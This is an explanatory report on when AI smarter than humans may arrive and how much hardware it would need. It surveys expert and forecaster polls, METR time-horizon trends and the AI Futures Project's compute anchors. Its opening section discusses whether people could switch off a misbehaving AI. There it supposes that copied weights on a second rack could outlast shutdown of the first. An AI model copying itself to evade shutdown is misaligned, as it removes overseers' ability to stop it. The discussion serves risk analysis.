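# How far off AI smarter than humans is, and how much computing power it needs

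## The question and the terms it depends on

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can do many kinds of intellectual work, such as writing, programming and mathematics. Most earlier AI systems each did one narrow task. Since about 2020, a handful of companies have built general-purpose AI by running enormous computations on specialised chips, and it has become more capable as those computations have grown. People disagree about when it will outdo humans at nearly all intellectual work, and how much hardware it will need to do so. The answers affect whether people could turn it off.

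One reassuring answer is that AI smarter than humans is far off, that the first such system would need a whole data centre, and that people could shut it down with the data centre's power switch if it misbehaved. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and at the time chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a well-known version in a 2023 interview with the BBC. He thought AI would eventually surpass human intelligence, but that this was years if not decades away, and he called the fear of a takeover within minutes "preposterously ridiculous". Accounts of his remark about the switch differ. Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* applies it to an AI as capable as a rat's brain, a step on the way to something greater. Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown* applies the same words to a highly advanced AI. Hardly anyone doubts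 that people could shut down an AI as capable as a rat, so only the broader reading is worth arguing about.

Any one of the three claims can be wrong while the other two are right. If such an AI arrived next year, it might still fill a data centre and people might still be able to switch it off, but they would have less time to prepare. There is some reason to suspect that forecasts put its arrival too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, and that superforecasters (people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions) had underestimated it even more.

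The claim about hardware could also fail on its own, since an AI might be decades away and then run on a single cabinet of chips. If someone copied the software to a second cabinet, switching off the first would not stop the copy. Even if the AI is decades away and does need a huge amount of hardware, its operators might leave it on because they had noticed nothing wrong or because too much depended on it. LeCun also told the BBC that people would not build a system they realised was unsafe, but that safeguard requires them to notice the danger before they build it.

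The longer AI smarter than humans takes to arrive, the smaller the machine it might need, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less hardware. Someone who is sure that it is forty years away therefore has less reason to be sure that it would need a whole building of computers.

### How companies make a model and run it

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with a fairly short program that combines them with what the user types in. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues for legal caps on AI computation, Aguirre (2025) puts the number of weights in the billions or trillions. The weights are like the sliders on a recording studio's mixing desk, whose positions determine how the sound going in is changed before it comes out.

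Training sets the model's weights. In its basic form, the model predicts the next token (a fragment averaging about three quarters of an English word) in a stretch of text, and a computer compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved it. This is repeated for trillions of tokens. Further training then rewards good answers and finished tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the model runs once for each new token. One set of weights in memory can serve many users at the same time, and this report counts each running stream of work as one copy.

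The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Aguirre gives a figure of 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros, for training the leading models of early 2025. Aguirre adds that if everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds without sleeping, that much work would take around a billion years. The largest training runs of late 2026 probably exceed that range, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks computing power, puts growth in training computation at about five times a year.

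Running the model takes far less computation than training it. Aguirre estimates that keeping pace with human text processing takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, but this looks about a thousand times too high. The estimate assumes that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used 560 trillion operations for each token it produced. A model does roughly two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition, so 560 trillion operations would imply 280 trillion weights, while Aguirre's own upper bound is "trillions". The figure makes sense if it is 560 billion. At Aguirre's pace of seven tokens a second, one copy then needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A machine of that speed would take between 80,000 and 800,000 years to train the model.

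That gap is why training a model and running it need such different hardware. The company wants its model in months, so it must spread the training over tens of thousands of chips or more and link them closely enough that they can keep adjusting one shared set of weights. A single copy of the finished model needs only enough memory to hold the weights and enough speed to produce text at a useful rate. Recent models do take more computation per answer, because they write out long chains of reasoning first, and each of those tokens takes as much computation as one the user sees.

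Raw FLOP also leaves out software efficiency, which AI developers have been improving while using more computation. Effective compute is the physical computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A company that doubles its chips and also finds a method that needs half the computation for the same result has quadrupled its effective compute. As *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out, nobody can measure software efficiency without first choosing a test of ability on which two models count as equal, so every figure for effective compute depends on the test chosen. The update also expresses doubt that any single number for training computation still determines what a model can do.

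### Four sizes of machine

Four sizes of hardware are enough to compare most claims about what AI needs. The smallest is a gaming graphics card, which fits in a home computer. The next is a server with eight AI chips, about the size of a chest freezer. The third is a rack, Nvidia's NVL72, which is a cabinet of 72 chips wired together to behave almost as one. *The 10T Threshold*, a newsletter article from Forward Future, compares it to a tall refrigerator. The largest is a data centre, which holds thousands of racks and the power and cooling equipment they need.

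| Machine | Memory for weights | Power | Rough price | US homes using the same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming graphics card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 32 gigabytes | 0.6 kilowatts | $6,000 | Less than one |
| Eight-chip server | 0.6 to 2.3 terabytes | 10 to 15 kilowatts | $300,000 to $500,000 | 10 to 15 |
| 72-chip rack (Nvidia GB300 NVL72) | 21 terabytes | 120 kilowatts | $3 million to $4 million | About 120 |
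| Largest data centres | Thousands of racks' worth | About 1 gigawatt | Tens of billions of dollars | About a million |

The prices are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. Buyers of the larger machines negotiate in private, and even the retail price of the card changes quickly. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices rose 35% in three months. The $6,000 in the table is based on Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, which puts the cheapest air-cooled versions at no less than three times the list price of about $2,000.

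The steps are very uneven. A server draws some twenty times the power of the card, and a rack draws about ten times the power of a server, but a one-gigawatt data centre could power more than 8,000 racks, or somewhat fewer after cooling. An AI that needs a whole data centre therefore needs thousands of times more power than one that needs a rack. This difference is easy to miss in conversation, because an AI that runs in a data centre may occupy only one rack there. Racks are normally kept in data centres because few other buildings can supply one with 120 kilowatts and remove the heat.

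Racks are also common. *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI's study of how much AI work the world's chips could handle, counts 1.9 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 1.5 million of its GB300 chips at the end of 2025. It assumes that all of them sit in 72-chip racks, which would make about 47,000 racks. Epoch AI measures the very largest sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. The biggest known site comes to 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

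To a first approximation, memory determines which hardware a model fits on. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs a terabyte, which is the memory of more than thirty gaming cards, one recent eight-chip server, or a twentieth of a rack.

### What counts as smarter than humans

"Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, usually means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work, but forecasters define it differently. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level in essentially every intellectual task, and says no single human meets that standard. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that would bring in $100 billion.

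The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, defines more exact milestones in its mathematical forecast, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The earliest, the Automated Coder, concerns only programming. A leading AI company has one when it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such a system could still be bad at legal work, or at judging which experiment to run next, a skill the group calls research taste. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, also requires research taste, because it must be able to take over all of AI research and development.

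Both of those are specialists. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, and it comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "smarter than humans". The group defines a superintelligence as an AI that is better than the best human in virtually every field, by twice the gap between that human and a median professional. Nobody has a scale for measuring that gap, so the factor of two is notional, but it does distinguish superintelligence from an AI that is only slightly better than the experts.

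Forecasts for AGI can depend heavily on how it is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. The 69-year gap is surprising because occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close.

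Definitions do not explain every disagreement, though. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) considered an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This requires less skill than TED-AI, which has to match the very best. Yet the experts' median date was 2050, while *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, provided nobody deliberately slows development. The cost cap makes the panel's standard harder to meet, but running costs are falling too fast for it to plausibly add two decades. Most of the gap must come from different beliefs about how fast AI is improving.

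### What the strongest models could do in December 2026

By December 2026 the strongest models were working unaided for long stretches, writing and running programs, looking things up and correcting their own errors. They had also proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes them completing very large software engineering jobs whose results are easy to check. That finding does not extend to work that is hard to check, which includes much of what experts do. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 126 points at its release in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 162 in June 2026. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR, an organisation that measures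 what AI systems can do, estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps four fifths of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had thought a speed-up of that size very unlikely so soon, and it was the evidence that most led them to bring their forecast dates forward.

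## What surveys of experts and forecasters say about the date

Most published dates for AGI come from asking people. Survey organisers define what they want predicted, ask how likely it is to happen at all and when it will happen if it does, and then combine the answers into a date. The way they do each step can move that date by years, and for some steps by decades.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows how much a survey's result can depend on the way the answers are combined. In 2023, some AI researchers estimated how many years it would take before machines had an even chance of being able to do every human occupation. The median, or middle, answer was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years because a few answers were enormous. Organisers therefore use the median or work with probabilities. In the second method, each person gives a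 few points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. The organisers fit a curve through each person's points and then average the curves. No one's probability for a given year can exceed 100%, so a few extreme answers can't dominate the average.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and the rest were economists, people from industry and researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

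In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI, meaning commercially available AI that outdoes strong professionals of 2025 at nearly all desk work, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed, and in what year that would happen, rather than asking directly when the system would exist. Agreement takes time, so the system would probably exist somewhat before the vote.

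The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People often quote the 2050 figure without the 80% that goes with it. Someone who accepts both figures thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%), not 50%. The same multiplication gives a 20% chance by 2039 (within 13 years), a 60% chance by 2065, and even odds in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the person with the median probability and the person with the median year need not be the same. But they show that the panel is a little more sceptical than its headline year suggests.

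The cost condition matters to the argument about data centres because the panel would not count an AI as AGI, however clever, if it needed a whole one-gigawatt data centre to replace one worker. If a strong professional costs an employer $150 an hour, the definition allows the AI to cost up to $750 an hour. The data centre uses a million kilowatt-hours of electricity every hour, which would cost $50,000 at five cents each, so electricity alone would exceed the limit more than sixty times over. An AI that needed a whole 72-chip rack per worker would cost far less than the limit. At $3.5 million spread over four years, the rack costs about $100 an hour, plus about $6 for power.

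The panel's 2050 forecast is therefore for AI that needs at most a few racks per worker. Anyone who cites it to show that AGI is far off cannot also assume that this AGI will need a data centre to do one person's job. An equally able but much more expensive system could arrive earlier without contradicting the forecast.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest surveys of AI researchers are the three that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest, which surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could take over every occupation. The table's 2016 figure for occupations, 122 years away, comes from *When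 Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

| Survey | Researchers | Even odds of "all tasks" | Even odds of "all occupations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | About 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The gap between the answers about tasks and occupations has appeared in every survey, so it is not a fluke of one sample. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they suggest some possible ones. Before answering the occupations question, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made automation look harder. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work, or estimated when employers would actually replace people, although they were asked to consider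 only what was feasible.

Respondents named "computer and mathematical" jobs most often as among the last to be automated, well ahead of healthcare jobs. Three years later, programming and mathematics are two of the things AI does best.

The answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents for the year by which AI would have a given chance of success, such as 50%. It asked the other half for the chance of success within a given number of years, such as 20. Both questions measure the same belief, but for "all tasks" the first group put even odds 17 years away and the second group put them 34 years away. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Nobody knows which version gives better predictions, so the organisers give the two equal weight, and the published 2047 is a compromise between them.

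The analyst's choices also affect the dates. When Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and occupations and took medians instead of means, the same 2023 responses gave a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is the better choice, and recommends against reducing the survey to a single year. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. They do not seem to have realised this, since only 10% of those AI Impacts asked thought that they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

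Forecasts also vary with who answers. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to manage all tasks 11 years earlier than the other researchers did.

### Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make a prediction and revise it at any time, give much earlier dates. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 of them was November 2030 for the first "general AI system", with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027.

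Metaculus's rules for deciding when these have happened differ from LEAP's. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the conditions for the full version. A single system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, while human judges ask difficult questions to unmask it. It must direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also score at least 90% on a broad test of knowledge and, according to Longterm Wiki, solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. The weakly general version is less demanding. Its conditions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, include solving the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*.

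80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers advice charity, argues that the full Metaculus definition is both too strict and too lax. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system that could do most remote jobs might still fail the model car test. A system could also meet every condition without being able to carry out a long project or have an original scientific idea. The second problem is more serious for the question of whether AI will be smarter than humans, because the Metaculus date could arrive with little else having changed.

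Requiring an AI to assemble a toy car may push back the website's forecast date for general AI. Another group of its forecasters expects the first superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. It would be odd for superintelligence to come first. The mismatch may arise because medians do not strictly add up and far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence, but forecasters may also expect an AI that outthinks everyone before one that can assemble a toy Ferrari.

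The Metaculus date has changed a good deal. According to 80,000 Hours, the median was 50 years away in 2020 and had fallen to about 2031 by early 2025, then rose to 2033 by February 2026. It has since fallen to November 2030, roughly where it stood at the start of 2025.

### How accurate these forecasts have been

Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 yet, but many of the same people have also made predictions about the next year or two. In a LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. An 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes four times out of five. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and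 while people were still filling it in, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert had predicted by the end of the year.

Forecasts from an earlier wave were less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected. The test had only 15 problems, though, so 33% meant five correct answers, and a jump of two or three problems is not much evidence about AI in general.

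The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. Three years later, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress since at least 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts on AI gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in time. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%. Yet the forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting green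 hydrogen to be far cheaper than it turned out to be and machines to capture many times more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

People who follow AI closely have made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI graded predictions for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom found the survey through an AI newsletter or its social media account. They were an unusual group, half of whom expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results.

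| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
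| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for test scores were mostly good, though OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score to 24% soon after the survey opened, which made forecasting easier for people who answered later. Revenue reached almost twice what even this enthusiastic group had predicted. The forecasters expected the public to worry about AI much more than it did.

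These results are little help in judging who is right about the date of AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later did about equally well. Two people can predict the same test scores for next year and still differ by decades on the date of AGI, because they disagree about how much such scores have to do with replacing a human worker.

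### Wording, lag and the value of pooling

An obvious objection to all these dates is that people make them up when asked, so the wording of the question influences the answer. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), describes an extreme case from the institute's work in 2023. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When they instead answered in the form "one in so many", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was about 750,000 times smaller. The chance of extinction is especially hard to estimate, and no survey about AGI has shown an effect nearly that large. But the doubling from 17 to 34 years in the AI Impacts survey is large enough that any single year is much less precise than it looks.

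People also seem to revise their forecasts only after something has happened. The AI Impacts date for all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The LEAP panel shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, its members compared AI's likely effect on society by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. Among the experts who answered both times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", on a par with electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. If news keeps moving people's views in the same direction, they could have revised them further beforehand.

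Defenders of surveys argue that pooling forecasts corrects for individual bias, because one person's excitement cancels out another's gloom. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth. But pooling only removes errors that differ from person to person. If nearly everyone expects AI to improve too slowly, the median forecast will also be too slow, however many people are surveyed.

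Pooling also doesn't correct for who chose to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI. This would normally be a reason to expect a later date than they forecast, but the enthusiasts have recently had the better record. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, who have an interest in talking up their products, were only slightly too optimistic over the past 18 months. Developments they predicted within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

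The survey dates are more likely to be too late than too early, but subtracting a fixed number of years from them would be a mistake, because crowds have also been too early. The Decoder reported a Metaculus median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, after the median had fallen by more than 16 years in about a year. The question was still open later in 2026. Adopting the long-term views of the best short-term forecasters may not work either, since people's accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

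AI might eventually forecast the date of AGI better than people can. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. No one knows how quickly that skill declines as questions become more unusual, and the date of AGI is a very unusual question.

A much easier alternative to asking forecasters is to extend the current trend. When the Forecasting Research Institute graded its tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat this simple rule, and the pooled median showed no sign of beating it either. That was partly because many of the questions concerned things that, unlike AI, change slowly.

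## Forecasts made by extending measured trends

To get a date by extending a trend, a forecaster needs a measure of AI ability that has risen steadily and a level that would count as reaching the milestone. Several measures have risen steadily for years, but the level is harder to choose, and the trends may not stay steady.

### Measuring a time horizon

The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which the LEAP panel tried to predict. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and works out how long a human expert takes to do each one. It then runs an AI on the tasks and records which ones the AI completes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR next fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The curve starts near 100% for the shortest tasks and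 falls towards zero for the longest. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

Suppose an AI completes 80% of the tasks that take people one hour and 50% of those that take people five hours. Its 80% horizon is one hour and its 50% horizon is five hours. Both horizons refer to the time people take. The AI itself might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes.

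METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced the current set of 228 tasks in January 2026. Thirty-one of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR has timed people on only five of those 31 and has estimated the times for the other 26.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The growth rate depends on which models are included, because the horizon has grown faster since about 2024. The table gives METR's doubling times for the 50% horizon and the yearly growth they imply.

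| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Released since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Released since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's earlier set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. But the speed-up is probably real, because the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers many more subjects, also roughly doubled during 2024.

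The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast pace would not last, and its best guess was a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. AI companies had made quick gains by expanding reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training used little computation at first, but companies could not keep multiplying it so easily once it took up a large share of their total.

Progress showed no sign of slowing by the spring of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had one of about 12 hours. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model above 16 hours, so the record had at least tripled in under five months. In March 2025, Todd had extended existing trends to the end of 2026, and later found that the resulting numbers were too low.

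The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon, and for a while it grew more slowly. Between GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% record nearly doubled, from 6.6 hours to 12, while the 80% horizon rose only from 55 minutes to 70. Some readers of the forum post suspected that measurement noise had inflated the 50% figures. Mythos Preview then reached 3.1 hours at 80%, which suggests that the slowdown was temporary.

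### Why estimates above 16 hours are unreliable

To find where the curve passes 50%, METR needs some tasks that the AI usually completes and some that it usually fails. Few of its tasks take people longer than 16 hours, so for a model that completes most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of results. The human times for those tasks are themselves mostly estimates. METR called measurements in this range "unstable and less meaningful", The Decoder reported, and does not give precise figures for them. The Mythos result means only that the horizon was probably above 16 hours.

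Even below that ceiling the figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to just over twelve.

Errors in the human times also distort the curve. If METR has overestimated how long some tasks take people, the AI is credited with completing long tasks that are really short. This flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for such errors could cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out much larger or smaller corrections.

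### What the measure leaves out

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can usually check the result. AI does best at this kind of work, partly because automatic checks make reinforcement learning easier. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen. It estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

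METR also times people who are new to the software they are working on. Rob Wiblin points out in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) that an employee who knew the software well might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks. A ten-hour horizon might therefore be a one-hour horizon for a company deciding whether to replace that employee.

A success rate of 50% is also too low for an AI working alone. Letting the AI try each task several times helps only with tasks it sometimes completes. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's rule of thumb is that these make up about a third of the tasks at an AI's 50% horizon, while the AI always completes another third and never completes the rest.

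These limits matter a great deal for what AI can do today, but less for when it could do more. At a doubling time of four months, correcting a tenfold overestimate of the horizon delays the forecast by only 13 months. If AI improved at screen-based work as fast as at programming, even a gap of 40 to 100 times would close in about two years. Anyone who thinks the milestones are decades away has to believe that growth will slow sharply, or that AI also needs abilities that no time horizon measures.

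### From a time horizon to a date

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, its term for an AI worth more to a leading company than the company's human programmers. This requires guessing what horizon such a system would have. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, used an 80% horizon of three years of human work, but lowered this to one year after seeing what Opus 4.6 could do. He estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months.

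A working year is about 2,000 hours, 645 times the 3.1 hours that METR measured for Mythos Preview in April 2026. That is 9.3 doublings, which would take 37 months at four months each, until May 2029. Keeping the three-year requirement would add only about six months.

Whether the doublings speed up or slow down matters more. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, the AI can complete tasks that take a year of work by May 2028, after 25 months instead of 37. If each takes 10% longer, it reaches that point in January 2031, after 57 months. One reason to expect the doublings to speed up is that an AI able to complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate would never reach.

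Nobody has enough data to tell which way the curve bends. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this setting alone in the AI Futures Model could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A forecast that can shift by 21 years because of a setting nobody can measure is not much use by itself, and the AI Futures Project looked for other measures to extend.

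### The three anchors of August 2026

The AI Futures Project published the result in August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It uses three methods, which it calls anchors, to estimate how much effective compute a company needs to develop an Automated Coder. One still uses time horizons. Another uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and the third uses those companies' revenue. The rest of the model forecasts when a company will have that much effective compute, allowing for growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with AI research.

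Uplift has the most weight in the combined forecast. It is harder to measure than a time horizon, but the value that would correspond to an Automated Coder is easier to specify.

### The uplift calculation

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to how fast engineers work, and an uplift of 2 means that they get twice as much done. The uplift minus one is therefore the extra work due to AI, and this is the useful quantity to extend. The AI Futures Project's simplest version assumes that this extra work doubles at a steady rate, so the calculation needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives.

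An increase from 2 to 20 raises the amount above 1 from 1 to 19. That 19-fold increase is 4.2 doublings, which take 21 months at five months each. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. The table repeats the calculation with other plausible values.

| Present uplift | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Growth in uplift minus one | Doublings | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 19-fold | 4.2 | May 2028 |
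| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 475-fold | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 4 | 20 | 3.5 months | 6.3-fold | 2.7 | Mid-2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 31-fold | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The present uplift of 1.04 is the low end of the 1.04 to 1.2 range found in a METR study. METR thinks these values are too low, because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. The uplift of 4 is the average answer in Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its own staff. The target of 32 comes from the full version of the AI Futures Model.

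The dates in the table vary surprisingly little. If AI now makes programmers 4% faster, the forecast date is only about three years later than if it makes them four times as fast, because each halving of the present extra speed delays the forecast by just one doubling time. Changing the doubling time has a larger effect. With Kokotajlo's other figures, a doubling time of ten months instead of five would give early 2030, and one of two years would give early 2035.

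The evidence for that doubling time is thin. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the estimated uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months after September 2025. The amount above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview, the subject of the later survey, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. The AI Futures Project argues that exaggeration by staff would not affect the growth rate unless they had come to exaggerate more.

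But part of the increase from 1.25 to 4 could come from comparing different groups in different ways. The 1.25 is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4 is a geometric mean. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February and found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier work on how badly people judge such things.

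A different objection, from a reader of the August forecast, is that a large uplift doesn't show that AI can work without people. If AI instantly did 95% of a programmer's work, the programmer would finish 20 times as fast. But a company that then dismissed its programmers would have nobody to do the other 5%, and might ship nothing. The full AI Futures Model handles this better than the simple sum, because it defines the milestone by whether AI can do the whole range of coding tasks, and calculates the uplift at that point instead of assuming it. The date then depends partly on whether AI will take years to master the last and hardest tasks, which nobody knows yet.

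### The revenue anchor

The third anchor relies on the idea that customers pay more for more capable AI. According to the AI Futures Project, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about tenfold a year at the index's recent pace. The group expects some slowing and assumes revenue will grow five- to sevenfold a year. It then guesses how much revenue the leading developer would have when it first had an Automated Coder.

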